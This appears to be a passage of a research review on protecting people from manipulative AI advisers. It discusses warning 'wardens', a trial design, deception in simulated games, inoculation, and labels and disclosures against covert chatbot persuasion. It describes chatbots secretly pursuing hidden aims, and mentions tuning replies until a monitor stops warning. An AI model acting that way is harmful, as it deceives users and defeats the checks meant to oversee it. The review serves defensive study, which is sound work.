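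Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations involve an adviser with a hidden goal. At the rates in the study, the warden would prevent 35 bad decisions and spoil about 77 good ones. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of conversations involve hidden steering. If giving in to manipulation is ten times as bad as rejecting good advice, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. A warden may therefore be worth using when someone is about to send money to a stranger, but not when they are asking for a recipe.

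Users also need to know how strongly a warning suggests that an adviser is dishonest. In simulated conversations, the warden sent more than twice as many high-risk warnings about dishonest advisers as about honest ones. A likelihood ratio of about 2 is weak evidence, so users who treat a warning as proof will reject a lot of good advice.

In other simulations, full explanations worked much better than a fixed notice that the conversation was risky. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice far more closely than people did, so this result needs checking with real users.

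### A test plan for a warning tool

A trial of a warning tool should count three kinds of error:

| Error | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Missed manipulation | The share of manipulative conversations in which the tool gives no warning before the user decides |
| False alarm | The share of honest conversations in which the tool gives at least one warning |
| Good advice wrongly rejected | The drop in the share of users who follow good advice from an honest adviser, compared with users who don't have the tool |

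The last two need separate counts because a user may ignore a false alarm, and because merely having the tool may make people suspicious. The trial could work like this:

1. Give the tool only what it will see in real use. It should have no access to the adviser's instructions or plans.
2. Include neutral advisers, honest advisers who openly argue for a good option, and advisers with hidden aims. Give some of the last group only an aim and no list of tactics, as Akbulut and colleagues did in one of their conditions. Use some models, tactics and personal problems that the tool's developers have never seen.
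3. Randomly assign users to the tool, to no warnings, or to a general notice that AI advice can be manipulative. If the general notice works just as well, the tool's detector adds nothing.
4. Record users' beliefs before and after the conversation, as well as what they decide. Let them leave whenever they like. Ask about their beliefs again some weeks later, without the tool.
5. Report the errors separately for people who are distressed, short of money or new to the subject. An acceptable average can hide a high rate of missed manipulation among them.
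6. Recalculate the results for a realistic share of manipulative conversations. Decide before the trial how many good decisions it is acceptable to lose for each bad one prevented.

The trial has to be fairly large. Suppose 80% of users follow good advice without the tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 8.6-point drop, researchers would need about 390 people with the tool and 390 without it, all talking to honest advisers. Wachowiak and colleagues had roughly 120 honest conversations in each group, so their estimate of the harm is uncertain.

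Developers should also repeat the test with an adviser that has had a chance to practise against the tool. A dishonest company could try different replies until one triggers no warning.

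## Strengthening people's own resistance

Most people who face a manipulator will have no tool to warn them, and the manipulator may understand them much better than they understand the manipulator. Researchers have used simulated players to study whether anyone in that position can resist, and have run experiments with people to find out which kinds of preparation help.

### Reasoning about someone who is a step ahead

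Depth of mentalising is how many layers of "she thinks that I think" a person or program can represent. Suppose a market trader watches which vase a customer looks at longest, then refuses to lower the price of that one. A naive customer looks at whatever she likes without thinking about the trader. The trader is one level deeper, because he reasons about what she wants. A shrewder customer is deeper still, because she knows what the trader is watching for. She lingers over a vase she doesn't want and gets a discount on the one she does.

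The trader misreads her because he assumes customers look at what they like. Given that assumption, her long look at the wrong vase is good evidence that she likes it, and he updates his beliefs correctly. He assigns a prior of zero to the possibility that she is pretending, so nothing she does can make him believe it.

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) argues that shallower agents can't escape deception by deeper ones, because modelling a deeper agent would require them to model their own reasoning from the outside. That is true in the paper's models, where every agent assumes that others are shallower than itself. But a real trader can at least suspect that a customer is planning something the trader hasn't thought of.

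The researchers give simulated agents a similar suspicion. They call their model ℵ-IPOMDP. (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph, and an IPOMDP is a standard model of an agent that must act without knowing what others believe or want.) The agent follows four steps:

1. It lists the types of opponent it knows about, and predicts how each would behave and how much it would earn against each.
2. It checks whether the opponent's actual behaviour is typical of each type, and whether its own earnings are within the expected range.
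3. It permanently rules out any type that fails either check.
4. If no type is left, it stops acting on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy.

The agent only has to notice that something is wrong, as a person might when a deal keeps turning out worse than promised. It doesn't have to work out what its opponent is doing.

### Twelve rounds of an ultimatum game

Alon and colleagues tested the model in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money that way; otherwise, neither gets anything.

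The receiver knows of three types of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two are self-interested. They start near zero and raise their offers when the receiver refuses, but differ in how much they insist on keeping. The receiver should refuse a self-interested sender's low offers until they improve, but accept whatever a random sender offers, because refusing a random sender achieves nothing.

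A deeper sender can exploit this by pretending to be random. It might first offer 0.5. By the paper's formula, a random sender makes that offer one time in 11, and a self-interested sender about one time in 235. If the receiver initially thinks the three types are equally likely, its estimate of the probability that this sender is random rises from 33% to 91%. The sender then offers 0.1 in each of the other 11 rounds, and the receiver accepts every time. The receiver ends up with 1.6 units, whereas a random sender would have given 6 on average.

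Bayes' rule doesn't detect the trick, because a random sender is exactly as likely to make eleven offers of 0.1 as any other sequence of eleven. The alarm instead checks whether the sequence looks typical. It compresses the list of offers with an ordinary file-compression program, since a repetitive list shrinks more than a random one. It also checks the receiver's earnings, which at 1.6 units are about four standard deviations below what random offers would bring. The receiver would conclude that this sender is none of the three types and would refuse all further offers. Each time the receiver refuses an offer of 0.1, the receiver loses 0.1 and the sender loses 0.9.

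A sender that can simulate the receiver will anticipate this. In the simulations without an alarm, the deceiver kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected. With the alarm, it had to vary its offers and make some better ones, and the ratio of its winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. But with some settings, the alarm cut the receiver's own winnings by more than half.

The second game was zero-sum, so one player's gain was the other's loss. One player knew which of two payoff tables applied, and the other had to infer it from the first player's moves. A deceiver that played as if the wrong table applied scored an average of about 7 points more per round than a shallower opponent. An opponent one level deeper than the deceiver recognised the bluff and took 2 points from it in each round. With the alarm, the outwitted deceiver detected that its opponent's behaviour didn't match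 any player it had a model of. It switched to the safest move, which in this game meant playing honestly, and both players then scored zero.

The main drawback is false alarms. With a strict alarm, the receiver often mistook a truly random sender for a deceiver and refused money it should have taken. Permanently ruling out types makes this worse. An honest partner with an independent 5% chance of failing the check in each round would have a 46% chance of failing at least once in 12 rounds. The alarm can even go off because a partner is more generous than expected. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive alarm could produce something like paranoia in people, without elaborate reasoning about others' motives.

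This evidence all comes from simulated games with known rules and only a few types of player. It shows that resistance doesn't require understanding the manipulator, but it doesn't show how well people can resist. A man who has been promised earnings on a dating site could try something similar by writing down how much he should have received by the end of the month, and stopping if the money doesn't arrive.

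### Inoculation

Such an alarm needs several rounds of evidence, by which time a person may already have lost money. Inoculation prepares people beforehand by showing them a manipulative technique in a weakened form. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. When the aim is to counter misinformation, researchers often call it prebunking. A full course has four parts:

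- A warning that someone may try to manipulate the person.
- A weakened example with an explanation, such as an advertisement whose offer "ends in ten minutes", followed by the point that the deadline discourages people from checking.
- Practice in recognising the technique, often in a game.
- A refresher some weeks later.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that inoculation also protected people against arguments the treatment hadn't covered. It also describes a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users were shown 90-second videos about emotional language, false choices and scapegoating. Inoculation can therefore reach many people with little effort, but the figure doesn't measure how many it protected. The paper argues that people who use AI likewise need to experience its failures for themselves, because being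 told about them isn't enough.

A meta-analysis of 42 studies with 42,530 participants (Lu, 2023) found that inoculated people rated misinformation as less credible (d = −0.36). The average inoculated person was more sceptical of it than about 64% of the comparison group. A review of 80 experiments on media literacy found that most programmes helped people detect misinformation, but had less consistent effects on whether it changed their attitudes.

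The protection from inoculation also fades. Work by Maertens and colleagues suggests that it lasts about a month after a text or video and less time after a game, though refreshers can extend it.

### Better judgement or more distrust

Someone can catch more false headlines by judging better or by becoming more suspicious of all headlines. Suppose a reader rejects 70% of false headlines and wrongly rejects 30% of true ones. After training, the reader rejects 80% of the false ones. If their judgement has improved, they might now wrongly reject only 20% of the true ones. If they have only become more suspicious, they will wrongly reject about 42%. A study that reports only the results for false headlines would show the same improvement in both cases.

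The difference between better judgement and greater suspicion matters a great deal when most headlines are true. If 10 in every 100 headlines are false, the reader makes 30 mistakes before training. Better judgement reduces this to 20, and greater suspicion raises it to 40.

Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes the dispute over whether inoculation makes people better at telling true stories from false ones or just more suspicious of all stories. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed earlier studies of inoculation games and found that players had become more likely to call any story false, but no better at telling true from false. Hoes and colleagues found the same pattern in new data the following year.

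Proponents replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford finds this fairly convincing but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as fake stories that were unrealistically easy to recognise, pooling the experiments wouldn't correct it.

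Another analysis, which pooled individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, supported the critics. Inoculation made people more likely to call information false, but no better at judging whether it was. Pfänder and Altay concluded in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, a presentation of their own meta-analysis, that it wasn't yet clear whether such programmes improve judgement or just make people more sceptical.

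Making people more sceptical would be a poor result, because they already err towards scepticism. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants from 40 countries. People were good at telling true news from false (d = 1.12), but better at recognising false news as false than at accepting true news as true (d = 0.32).

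Practice with feedback may help people tell true news from false. In six experiments with inoculation games, players who also did exercises with feedback on whether their answers were right got better at this, mainly because they recognised more of the real news. Inoculation programmes should therefore include true stories in both the training and the test.

### Warnings and labels against AI persuaders

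Most inoculation studies use headlines or social media posts, which don't respond to the reader. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning before a conversation with a chatbot. The warning said that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, which tried to change their views.

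The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). It did not significantly lower their trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added no significant protection, so a warning can be useful even when nobody knows the manipulator's aim.

The effect was small in absolute terms. The warning reduced how far people moved by a pooled average of about 2 points on a 100-point scale, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points. That reduction is closer to a quarter than a half, probably because the two averages weight the experiments differently. The researchers didn't test whether the warning makes people resist good advice.

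Labels that only identify the speaker as an AI do much worse. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that was secretly arguing for a policy. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure rules took effect.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
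|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label gave people no new information, since at least 98% of those without it also knew they were talking to an AI. But this can't be the whole explanation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a written message about a policy. Without a label, only 31% thought an AI had written it, yet people who saw an AI label changed their views almost exactly as much as those who saw none. Even when a label gives people new information about who wrote a message, it doesn't show them what the message is meant to achieve.

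Disclosing the aim worked better, but it depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot. It also hurts honest campaigns. Even though the disclosure was entirely true, people who saw it judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

Disclosure doesn't always help, either. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22% of the time when they used an ordinary search page, and 61% of the time when they talked to a chatbot that promoted these books. Warning people about the promotion and labelling the sponsored books reduced the chatbot figure to 55.5%. This drop could be due to chance, but given the study's margins of error, the true effect could still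 be as large as about 12 points.

Low stakes may explain why the results differed from those of the political experiments. The book was free, and the sponsored books were on average no worse than the others, so people had little reason to avoid them. Warnings may work better when people have a view they want to defend.

Practice may also help people resist manipulation by chatbots. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model being trained. Afterwards they were more resistant to potentially manipulative persuasion and viewed ethical AI recommendations more positively. A good programme should achieve both, but the researchers have not yet established how this one works.

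### Waiting and asking someone else

A delay before deciding should help most against false urgency, because it gives people time to check the story. None of the experiments above tested a delay, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. Consumer laws often let customers cancel a purchase within a few days, but the legal scholar Jeff Sovern found that only about 1% did so after receiving written notice of this right.

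Salvi and colleagues found something similar. After they told participants which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade. In both cases, however, people had already made their choice, and keeping it took no effort. With a personal rule to wait a day before sending money to a stranger, by contrast, someone who does nothing keeps the money, so the rule deserves a proper test.

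Another person can provide facts the manipulator has left out, and can also make disagreement easier. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone else in the room had given it. This fell to between 5% and 10% if one other person disagreed, and a dissenter helped even when their answer was also wrong. The finding is relevant to AI swarms, which can make a fringe view look unanimous. But it may not apply in the same way online, because Asch's participants sat in a room with the majority, while someone reading a feed may not know which accounts belong to real people.

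If nobody is available to ask, a second AI can act as an adviser, as the warden did in tests by Wachowiak and colleagues. In their simulations, even wardens much weaker than the manipulator cut its success rate by an average of 21 percentage points. This fits the idea that a defender can notice something wrong without out-thinking the manipulator. Advisers that explain a chatbot's tactics during the conversation, as in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, can also help.

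People rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, so a dishonest adviser could do a lot of damage. Choosing an adviser from a company with no stake in the decision would be safer.

### Long relationships

Nearly all of these experiments lasted minutes, but a companion chatbot or a romance scammer can try to influence someone for months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is a rare longer test. Its 3,160 participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot platform. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly promoted one view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

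Attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. Among people who had used an unmodified chatbot, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end shifted them by 0.36. If the standard deviation were 25 points on a 100-point scale, these shifts would be about 1 point and 9 points. The researchers attribute the difference to how rarely conversations suited to persuasion come up naturally.

This is reassuring about politics, which many users seldom discuss with a chatbot. It is less reassuring for someone who asks a chatbot about their marriage or health every evening, because the chatbot has a daily chance to persuade them. The experiment didn't test any protection, so it can't show whether warnings keep working over months. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that disclosures may lose their effect as people get used to them.

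### Which measure for which threat

In this table, "untested" means that none of the studies above covers the case. Few studies have tested whether training protects older adults.

| Measure | Single message or conversation | Long relationship | False consensus among many accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | Helps people recognise misinformation for some weeks, but may also increase distrust of true news | Untested, and would need refreshers | Untested |
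| General warning about AI persuasion | Reduced political persuasion by up to half | Untested, and people may stop noticing it | Untested, and people may not realise that the accounts are AI-run |
| AI label | No measurable effect | Untested, but users usually know already | Untested, but could reveal that apparent people are machines |
| Disclosure of the aim | Halved political persuasion, but had no clear effect on a choice of book | Untested | Untested, and covert operators won't provide it |
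| Delay before deciding | Untested; cancellation rights afterwards do little | Untested, but cheap to try before any payment | Untested, but gives time for corrections to appear |
| Another person | Untested against AI persuaders | Untested, and manipulators may try to isolate the target | One dissenter greatly reduced conformity in laboratory groups |
| Second AI as adviser | More than halved the success of hidden goals, but cost some good decisions | Untested | Untested, and it would need to see more than one conversation |
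| Comparing results with written expectations | Little use, because there is too little to compare | Supported only by simulated games | Untested |
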